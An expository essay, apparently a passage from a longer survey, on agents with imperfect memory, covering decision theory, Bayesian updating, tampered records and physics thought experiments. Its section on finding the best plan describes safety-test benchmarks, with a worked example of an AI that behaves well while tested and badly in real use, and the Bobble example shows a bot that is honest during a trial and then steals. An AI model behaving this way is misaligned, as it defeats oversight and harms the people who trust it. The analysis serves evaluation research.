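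When other people are involved, a better memory can make everyone worse off. Alice is considering giving her savings to Bobble, an investment bot with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, it gets nothing and the game ends. If it cheats afterwards, it can steal her money. As long as Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over, it does best to behave honestly, so Alice can trust it and both of them profit. With perfect recall, it would behave honestly during the trial and then steal the money. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't invest.

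A lone agent can always ignore what it remembers, so recall never lowers the value of its best plan. But recall can keep it following a bad plan. In another example from Berker and colleagues, a forgetful agent has only one plan that it would never want to change, and this plan is worth 1. With perfect recall, it has a second such plan, which is worth almost nothing. Under that plan, the agent avoids a certain point because it would choose badly there, and it has no reason to correct that choice because it never gets there.

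### Finding the best plan

An agent that forgets can still act as if it were maximizing one utility function by following the policy with the highest expected utility. However, an observer may not recognise this. For example, someone who doesn't know that a driver forgets would struggle to explain why he randomizes, since a driver with a perfect memory would have no reason to.

The agent may also fail to find the best policy. The driver only has to maximize 4p − 3p², but Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) that the general problem is as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial over a set of probabilities. Even telling whether some plan reaches a target value or every plan falls short of it by a fixed margin is NP-hard. Berker and his colleagues prove that when an agent can add only a few distinctions to its memory, picking the most useful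 ones is also NP-hard, even with a device that instantly gives the value of the best plan for any decision problem.

In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first set of benchmarks for these problems, with 61 decision trees, some with more than 20 million nodes. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, finished on only 17. Other methods look for a plan that no small change would improve, the standard a causal thirder uses. Ordinary gradient descent found such a plan in 44 cases, and RM+, from a family of methods previously used mainly for games like poker, found one in 55.

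These plans were usually good. In the cases the paper lists where Gurobi finished, the other methods also found the best plan. But on one randomly generated tree with about 35,000 nodes, Gurobi found a plan worth 1.00 before it ran out of time, while the other methods' plans were worth between 0.92 and 0.95.

Some of the benchmarks model safety tests in which an AI system can't tell whether it is in a simulation or in real use. In a simple example, the system scores 10 for behaving badly in real use, 1 for behaving well in real use, and nothing if it behaves badly in a test. Each of the first two turns has an 80% chance of being a test. Otherwise the turn is real and the game ends after it. A third turn is always real. If the system can't remember earlier turns, its best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, for an expected score of 2.43. If it could count its turns, it would behave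 well on the first two and badly on the third, for an expected score of 6.76. The chance that it behaves badly in real use would rise from 22% to 64%, so the testers have good reason to prevent it from keeping a record.

### The road to Shangri-La

Coherent agents are supposed to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which never turns certainty into doubt. In 2003, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a traveller who seems to be an exception. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide his route there. If it lands heads, he goes through the mountains. If it lands tails, he goes by sea, and when he arrives, the guardians replace his memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. He knows these rules in advance.

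If the coin lands heads, the traveler is certain of this while he is on the mountain road. Nobody alters his memory, and nothing surprising happens when he arrives. But in Shangri-La, he knows that he would remember the mountains whichever way he had come. Arntzenius concludes that he should now give heads a probability of only 1/2.

Losing his certainty doesn't have to expose the traveller to a sure loss. Suppose a bookmaker makes the same offers to everyone who reaches Shangri-La. The traveller gives heads an even chance both before the toss and after he arrives, so the bets he accepts at those times can't add up to a loss whichever way the coin lands. On the road he knows how it landed, so he won't accept a losing bet there either. A bookmaker who made offers only to people who had come through the mountains could be sure of winning money from him, but only by using information that the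 traveller has lost.

One way to get Arntzenius's answer is to go back to the probabilities the traveller had before the journey and update them on the evidence he has now. He was certain to remember the mountains after either result, so the probability of heads is

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½.

In *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, Titelbaum (2007) develops Generalized Conditionalization, a more general rule for what to believe after losing information. The essay *person moments make sense of anthropics* argues that such cases need no special rule, because your past self's beliefs are just another source of information.

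In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) rejects the idea that your evidence consists only of how things seem to you now. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, although he doesn't remember how he found out. He thinks his evidence is the fact that they won, which his memory has preserved since 2005. Memory stops preserving evidence if you get a good reason to distrust your memory. The traveller has such a reason, because only a coin toss saved him from a false memory. Weatherson therefore agrees that the traveller should lose his certainty.

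But Weatherson disagrees with the other approach about a different traveller, Sati. Before the journey, everyone has to eat either Vegemite or Marmite. Sati has always preferred Vegemite, and the guardians send her through the mountains without changing her memory. People who choose Marmite face the coin toss. If they go by sea, the guardians give them false memories of the mountains and of a lifelong preference for Vegemite. Sati learns this when she arrives. Her memories seem just like those of Joe, a Marmite eater who came by sea.

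Weatherson thinks Sati still knows how she came, and that Joe shouldn't be confident about how he came. Sati would have had reason to distrust her memory if she had grown up liking Marmite, but that doesn't give her reason to distrust it now. Otherwise, the mere possibility of being a brain in a vat would give everyone reason to distrust their memories. If he is right, two people in the same present state of mind can have different evidence, which contradicts Hedden's view that rationality depends only on one's present mental state.

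Sati and Joe can't tell their situations apart, so they can't follow a policy that treats them differently. Suppose half of all travellers choose Marmite. Out of 100 travellers, 50 will have real memories of choosing Vegemite and 25 will have false ones. If all 75 pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 to anyone who came through the mountains, those with real memories gain $5 in total and those with false memories lose $22.50. Weatherson can reply that Sati was never at risk, because she already liked Vegemite when she set out. This reply is fair if she plans from the start of the journey, but not if she plans from before she had any tastes.

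His own view also leaves it unclear why doubts about your memory should take away evidence that it has in fact preserved. If memory were a source of evidence, the explanation would be easy, because you should ignore a source when it is unreliable.

### Keeping beliefs that the evidence no longer supports

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that agents should sometimes keep a belief after their evidence for it has faded. Suppose you set up a machine that will make a perfect copy of you and your kitchen. Before it runs, you are sure that you once went to school. Afterwards, you and your copy have the same apparent memories. If you go only by your present evidence, you can't tell which one you are, so you become less sure that you went to school. Before the machine runs, a bookmaker could charge you 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went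 to school, and then buy it back afterwards for 60 cents. You would lose 30 cents needlessly, because nobody has interfered with your memory and you could have kept your original belief.

Another of his examples shows that counting only genuine memories as evidence doesn't always avoid such losses. A treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. You look in the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, someone replaces your memory of it that night with a memory of an empty chest. On Wednesday, you will remember two empty chests wherever the treasure is.

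If genuine memories always counted as evidence and false ones never did, your confidence that the treasure is in the blue chest would rise from 1/3 to nearly 1 if it was there, and to 1/2 if it wasn't. A bookmaker could therefore sell you a ticket for 66 cents that pays $1 if the treasure isn't in the blue chest, and buy it back on Wednesday for 51 cents. Schwarz advises updating as if you had learned nothing, which leaves your confidence at 1/3. Weatherson can accept this too, because you have an obvious reason to distrust your memory.

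Schwarz has applied similar reasoning to Shangri-La. When the traveller arrives, his beliefs about the journey stop depending on what he believed on the road. He can choose in advance how to update, but any rule he chooses must give the same result for both routes. With a fair coin, returning to 1/2 is the sensible choice among the remaining rules.

### Losing the record on purpose

An agent may also have good reasons to forget. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) considers games in which each player chooses a program to play for them, and the memory it uses may reduce the player's payoff. The program's internal states determine which situations the player can tell apart, so players in effect choose their own information sets. If remembering something would lower the payoff by more than the information would raise it, the best program forgets it. The absentminded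 driver, for example, should do without his pencil mark if using it would lower his payoff by more than the 8/3 he would gain from it.

This approach also helps with a puzzle about the game with the two envelopes. The best plan is to stop after heads, so if you are in the room and know that you followed the plan, you can infer that the coin landed tails. Yet under the game's description, you can't tell. Halpern and Pass argue that the description must specify whether you know your plan and whether you would remember changing it. A program's internal states make this explicit.

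Switching programs halfway through is then the same as using a third program from the start, which runs like the first until the switch and like the second afterward. If the third program were better, the agent would normally have chosen it in the first place. Halpern and Pass prove that, under natural assumptions about costs, planning ahead and reconsidering along the way lead to the same choices, even though the agent forgets.

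Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, consider agents that forget to make a deal possible. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves a reminder that you took it. This could solve a problem identified by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it but has no need to pay once she has seen it. If the buyer can commit to forgetting the information unless she buys it, the seller can safely show it to her.

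Once the buyer has seen the information, she would rather keep it without paying, so something has to make her forget. Schlegel and Sun suggest running AI agents inside secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running and that deletes the information afterwards. They note that researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. The seller also has to trust that the buyer hasn't kept a hidden copy, because her promise to forget is only useful if he believes it.

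### Memories that someone else can rewrite

Theoretical models of ideal agents usually assume that nothing can tamper with the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring drop this assumption in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. Their agent can test its record by working out what it would have done at each step, given the observations in the record. If the record contains an action the agent would not have taken, the record is false.

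A record that passes this test may still be false. The environment can let the agent act for a while, delete the second half of the record, and change the last remaining observation. The agent would have taken every action that remains, so it notices nothing. The environment can keep doing this forever.

A reliable clock would reveal that steps were missing, but the environment could replace them with invented ones. Orseau and Ring argue that it could do this endlessly to an agent that seeks rewards or accurate predictions, because its behaviour can become predictable enough to forge. They think an agent that seeks only knowledge would be harder to fool, because the environment can't consistently predict what it will do.

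Being unpredictable can also help when the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and rewards it only for doing something different from what it did on its second turn. A deterministic agent always does the same thing, so it never earns the reward. An agent that chooses at random between two actions earns it half the time. But a random agent can't easily check its record, because many different actions would be consistent with its policy. Orseau and Ring leave this problem open.

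False records are especially dangerous for an agent with a preferential gap. Suppose it has turned down A in favour of B, and someone changes the entry "turned down A" to "turned down B+", where B+ is a better version of B. Thornley's rule now forbids the agent to keep B and allows it to take A-, so it always swaps B for A-. Its overall chance of ending up with A- is 50%, twice as high as if it had forgotten. An agent with complete preferences would ignore the entry, although false evidence could still mislead it.

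An agent that knows its memory may be false has to consider which environments could have produced that memory, and it may not even know how long it has existed. Orseau and Ring suggest assigning higher probability to simple environments and to earlier times, but they suspect no single assignment is correct.

### What an outside record restores

Some agents need only a very short record. The note "turned down A" is enough for the agent with a preferential gap, and Lenny only needs to count his turns. The note protects the first agent from ending up with A-, though the agent's preferences remain incomplete.

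A record is less useful if whatever damages the agent's memory can also damage the record. Suppose the traveller to Shangri-La keeps a diary, and the guardians manage to forge the diaries of a fraction f of the people who come by sea. If his diary says that he came through the mountains, the probability that he did is

1 / (1 + f).

This is 91% if they forge one diary in ten, but only 50% if they forge them all. A witness whose memory the guardians can't alter would be better. Weatherson imagines that the traveller has a hidden camera in his glasses, and that a friend, Laurie, watches the journey on a distant screen. Laurie can be sure which way he came. If he can call her and has reason to trust her, he can be sure again.

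An agent may still do better without a reliable record if other people would know it had one. If Bobble kept a log of its dealings with Alice, it would know when the free trial was over, and Alice would have no reason to trust it with her savings.

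## Whether forgetting can change which past an agent has

In the cases so far, an agent that forgets loses knowledge of its past, but the past itself stays the same. Altering the Shangri-La traveller's memory doesn't change whether he came by sea. A few writers, however, think that an agent that erases the right memories may no longer have the past those memories were about.

### Why the past seems closed

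The usual argument that no decision can affect the past is that what has happened has happened. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, thinks this proves less than it seems to. In his example, a father hears on the radio that his son's ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and he prays that his son is one of them. He is asking God, who could have foreseen the prayer, to have saved his son at the time, rather than to make a drowned man not have drowned.

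Dummett rejects the argument that the father's prayer is pointless because it can't help if his son has drowned and isn't needed if he survived. During the war, Londoners used the same argument against going to air-raid shelters. If a bomb is going to kill you, the shelter won't help, and if it isn't, you don't need the shelter. The argument is bad because you may survive only by taking shelter, and it is no better when applied to the past.

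Dummett uses another example to find the real difference. The young men of a tribe spend two days travelling to a lion hunt, two days hunting and two days coming home. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after four. Whenever he has stopped dancing after four days, the men have turned out to be cowards.

To change his mind, we could ask him to dance after observers have reported that the men were cowards. If he often dances and the reports are true, he should doubt that the dance works. If his legs refuse to move, it looks as if the men's cowardice is stopping him. But suppose the observers usually turn out to have lied when he dances. He could then still believe that dancing makes earlier bravery more likely and that he is free to dance, but he would have to give up a third belief, that he can find out what the men did independently of what he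 intends to do.

Dummett argues that nobody can keep all three beliefs, and he sees no way to dissuade the chief from giving up the third. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that bringing about the past makes as much sense as bringing about the future, but denies that we need to restrict what the agent can know. A causal decision theorist could object earlier in the argument, because a dance can be evidence of bravery without causing it.

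Forgetting doesn't put an agent in the chief's position. Suppose the father learns that his son isn't on the list of survivors and then forgets. He is in doubt again and may well pray again. But the list still exists, and anyone can check it without asking what he intends to do.

*Agency in Physics* (Rovelli, 2020) gives a physical explanation of why we can affect only the future. The basic laws of physics don't favour either direction of time. When one ball hits another, the collision changes the second ball's later motion if we hold its earlier motion fixed, and its earlier motion if we hold its later motion fixed. Rovelli attributes the difference between past and future to entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which was very low in the distant past and has been rising since. This rise allows events to leave traces, such as footprints and memories.

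At the scale of everyday life, there are enough traces to fix a single past, but they are compatible with several futures. What happens in the agent's brain partly determines which future comes about. (Rovelli thinks talk of agents and memories makes no sense at the scale of particles.) *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) likewise uses the abundance of records to explain why, if Donald Trump had pressed the nuclear button, the future would have been very different but the past much the same.

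Rovelli also notices that memories and actions are both traces, the first left by the world on an agent and the second by an agent on the world. Both require entropy to rise. Choosing one of N options creates log₂ N bits of information, so even a choice between two options requires a minimum increase in entropy.

An agent's memory is only one of many traces of its past. If Abraham forgets his journey, his sandals are still worn, his neighbours still remember watching him leave, and Isaac is still wary of him. On Rovelli's account, Abraham's past is as fixed as before.

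### Escaping a disaster by forgetting it

Mitra (2018) argues in *Changing the past by forgetting* that an agent can escape such a past if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. In this interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. A branch's weight gives the probability that an observer will find herself in it. Mitra also assumes that an observer's conscious state contains a finite amount of information, like a computer's memory, so observers in different branches can be in exactly the same state.

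Imagine a machine that backs up its memory every day. If it learns that a disaster is coming, it restores the last backup and so erases the news. It also restores the backup at random now and then, for no reason connected with disasters. Let p be the probability of a disaster, and q the fraction of disaster-free cases in which the machine resets anyway. The probability that it resets is

p + (1 − p)q,

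and after a reset, the probability that it faces a disaster is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p is 0.001 and q is 0.1, the machine resets with probability 0.1009. Its chance of facing the disaster after a reset is 0.001 / 0.1009, or about 1 in 100.

Before the reset, a machine that has heard the news is certain to face the disaster. Afterwards it has the same memories as every other machine that reset, and about 99% of those are safe. Mitra concludes that the reason for the reset is no longer settled, so the machine can be almost sure of escaping. By the same reasoning, he advises against testing for disasters that nobody can prevent, and suggests that the result of a football match may be open again if you forget the score and then watch a recording.

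Mitra accepts that the same formulas hold in a universe with only one branch. There, the 1 in 100 would only describe the machine's ignorance, and the disaster would still be coming. In a many-worlds universe, he thinks, nothing determines what the machine will find when it looks again. One could reply that the coming disaster has already affected the machine, so that its restored state differs between the two kinds of branch. Mitra grants that its exact physical state may differ, but sees no reason why its conscious state must.

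### Whether anyone gains

The effect of the resets is easier to see with a million branches of equal weight:

| | Disaster coming | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The machine resets | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| The machine doesn't reset | 0 | 899,100 |

Disaster strikes in 1,000 branches whether or not any machine erases its memory, and Mitra acknowledges that the total probability stays at p. If resetting really gives each machine a new chance of being in any of the 100,900 reset branches, then on average about 990 of the 1,000 doomed machines will escape. But each of the 99,900 safe machines takes on a risk of about 1%, so on average about 990 of them will face disaster instead.

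The forum post *Magic by forgetting* proposes forgetting as a way to cure a rare disease. The patient meditates until he forgets that he is ill, so that his state of mind matches that of his healthy copies who are meditating for other reasons. A commenter replied that the expected gain across all the copies is zero. With three copies, one of them ill, the sick one gets a 2/3 chance of a cure and each healthy one gets a 1/3 chance of falling ill. The author agreed, but asked whether someone who knows he is ill, and doesn't care about his copies, would still benefit from trying it. If so, his healthy copies would be worse off for taking part, so the trick works only if they forget for some unrelated reason, such as falling asleep.

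This selfish version depends on a strong assumption about personal identity, that all observers with the same memories are a single subject who could turn up in any of their futures. Soltau's *Interactive Destiny* defends Mitra's conclusion but limits it to an individual defined by a structure of information, rather than a human being in the usual sense of a body and mind. If the machine is a particular piece of hardware, the disaster is heading for that hardware whatever is in its memory.

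Commenters on *Magic by forgetting* also disagreed about whether "I will wake up as copy A" states a fact. One thought that it only reflects what the speaker has decided to count as "me". Another compared the copies to identical balls. If someone shuffles your ball with others, you no longer know which one is yours, but one of them still is. The reset doesn't save the doomed machine on either view, since on the first there is no fact to change, and on the second the reset only hides the fact.

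Even someone who accepts Mitra's view of the subject has no reason to adopt a policy of erasing bad news before any arrives. At that point, the machine's chance of disaster is 0.001 with or without the policy. If a warned machine could save itself half the time, remembering the warning would reduce this chance to 0.0005, while erasing it would leave the chance at 0.001.

A LessWrong post called *Are you more real if you're really forgetful?* raises a similar question about trivial memories. Suppose two branches differ by a single photon. In one of them it hits your eye, and you see a faint red flash and then forget it completely. The post tentatively suggests that you were in both branches at first, split in two when you saw the flash, and merged again when you forgot it. If so, you could exist in more branches by giving yourself amnesia.

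One reply imagines a hundred copies of you in separate cells. A guard tells one copy that he will be shot tomorrow and offers to erase his memory of the warning. He accepts, reasoning that he could then be any of the hundred and would have a 99% chance of living, but the guards still shoot him the next day. The author had also suggested that a dog crossing your yard might leave no lasting difference between two branches. Another reply uses chaos theory to argue that even a dog changes the weather enough to affect what you later see. If so, forgetting the dog wouldn't make the branches alike again.

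A third commenter suggested that you could value a universe with many copies of you without expecting to be any of them. That preference is coherent, but it doesn't help the prisoner. His plan works only if he has a real chance of waking up in another cell, and valuing the other prisoners doesn't give him one.

### Memories without a past

Mitra's machine loses at most a day of its past. A more extreme case is a Boltzmann brain, which forms by chance from randomly moving particles, in exactly the state your brain is in now, and falls apart a moment later. It has a lifetime of memories but no past. Such an event is extremely unlikely, but in a universe that lasts long enough, these brains could far outnumber ordinary observers, and you might then conclude that you are probably one of them.

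*Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (Rovelli and Wolpert, 2024) sets out the reasoning, which starts from the known laws of motion, which work the same in both directions of time, and everything we can observe now, including memories and documents. On this reasoning, the order we see is improbable, but a past with even lower entropy would be more improbable, so the order more likely came from a recent chance fluctuation.

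They accept that this conclusion follows from its premises, but think the premises leave something out. The laws describe how things change over time, so nobody could discover them from a single moment. Physicists learned them from past experiments, which we know about only through records. If those records are reliable, we have a real past and are not Boltzmann brains. If they aren't, we have no reason to believe the laws that the argument depends on.

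Rovelli and Wolpert compare the standard argument to a murder case. A video shows Bob at the scene, he had a motive, and his fingerprints are on the gun, but a second video shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and firing it. Bob looks guilty only if someone hides the second video. Similarly, the standard argument relies on the laws but leaves out the assumption that made them credible.

This doesn't prove that you aren't a Boltzmann brain. Rovelli and Wolpert consider that about as likely as your being a butterfly's dream, which no evidence could rule out either. In a follow-up paper, *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (2025), Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst warn that arguments on both sides can easily become circular. According to SciTechDaily's *What if Your Memories Never Happened?*, they find that much depends on whether you start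 from the present state of the universe or from a low-entropy beginning, and that current physics doesn't settle which starting point to use.

The traveller to Shangri-La distrusts his memory of the road because he trusts his memory of the guardians' rules. This gives him better grounds for doubt than someone who doubts every record at once and so has nothing left to base the doubt on. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, call this problem "cognitive instability", a term they take from the cosmologist Sean Carroll.

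Their paper is an adversarial collaboration, in which two people who disagree write up their dispute together. Müller thinks that a person is a pattern of information, which an ordinary observer and a Boltzmann brain can both contain, so it makes no sense to ask which of them you are. You can still ask what you will experience next. In his theory, a continuation is more probable if a short computer program could produce it from your present state. Ordinary life continuing is much simpler in this sense than sudden disintegration, so you should expect it however many Boltzmann brains there are.

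McQueen objects that the pattern includes more than you are aware of. An insect's nervous system may register the edge of a table before the insect notices it, and a Boltzmann brain's state might contain signs of the chaos around it, which would make disintegration the predictable continuation. Müller replies that nearly all such brains would arise independently of their surroundings, so their states would contain almost no information about what comes next.

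*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) agrees with Müller and argues that without a built-in preference for some patterns over others, you would have to conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain, even in a universe that contains none.

Müller's theory, like Mitra's argument, identifies an observer with a state and not with a body, so it might eventually be able to describe what happens to the machine that resets. It can't yet, because its present mathematical model assumes that agents never forget anything. *Law without law* (2017), Müller's earlier paper on the theory, leaves memory erasure to future work.

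For practical purposes, an agent can ignore the possibility that it is a Boltzmann brain, because such a brain falls apart before it can carry out a decision. If the agent is choosing a policy for everyone in its present state, only the ordinary observers will last long enough to follow it, and their records are mostly real.

### An agent whose history runs backwards

Forgetting an event leaves other traces of it in place, so the hardest case is one in which every trace disappears. In *What is it like to be unitarily reversed?*, Evans considers a version of the physicist Eugene Wigner's thought experiment. Wigner's friend enters a perfectly sealed laboratory, measures a quantum system and writes down the result. Someone outside then reverses every physical process in the laboratory until everything in it, including her, is exactly as it was when the door closed. She comes out no older, with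 a blank notepad and no memory of the measurement.

Evans contrasts the friend with a patient who is awake during an operation but takes a drug that makes her forget it. The surgeon remembers the operation, and the hospital has a file on it, but no record of what the friend did exists inside or outside the laboratory.

This comes much closer to reopening the past than Mitra's reset does. Mitra describes a similar experiment by the physicist David Deutsch, in which the observer remembers making a measurement but not its result. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, the reversal returns the measured particle to its original state, and a later measurement can confirm this. Simply forgetting the result wouldn't have this effect, because the surroundings would still hold the information. *Quantum erasing the memory of Wigner's friend* (2020) explains that a trace in a single part of the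 memory is enough to affect later measurements, so perfect erasure is practically impossible for anything as large as a note on paper.

The events in the laboratory may also never have been facts for anyone but the friend. In classical physics, a sealed system could eventually return almost exactly to its starting state, and we would still think everything in between had happened. Evans argues that this is harder to say in quantum theory. A 2020 theorem by Bong and colleagues shows that, if quantum mechanics applies to observers like the friend, we can't treat her result as a fact for everyone without giving up another reasonable assumption. We would have to allow influences between events that no light signal could connect, or deny that the experimenters choose their measurements freely.

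Evans also asks whether the person inside the laboratory is still an agent. An agent acts on the world, but her actions never affect anything outside the laboratory, and the reversal undoes their effects inside it. She may not even be able to choose, if Rovelli is right that choosing requires entropy to rise, and if entropy can't rise in a process that someone could perfectly reverse. One could reply that entropy rises inside the laboratory at first and falls again during the reversal, and Evans leaves the question open.

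If she can choose, her decisions constrain her later self less than any merely forgotten decision does. If someone could reverse Abraham's whole journey in this way, with Isaac included, Abraham would be at home with the same options as a man who had never set out, including staying there. Isaac would trust him as before, and Abraham would have no plan left over from the journey and nothing to infer from it.

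The friend's decisions can still matter to her while she is making them. Evans supposes that the friend will be tortured in the laboratory if her measurement comes out a certain way, and that the reversal will follow. She should fear this beforehand, because she is as closely connected to the woman in the laboratory as she would be without the reversal. If that woman could choose between an hour of torture and a minute, she would have an excellent reason to choose the minute, although nobody could ever find out that she had.
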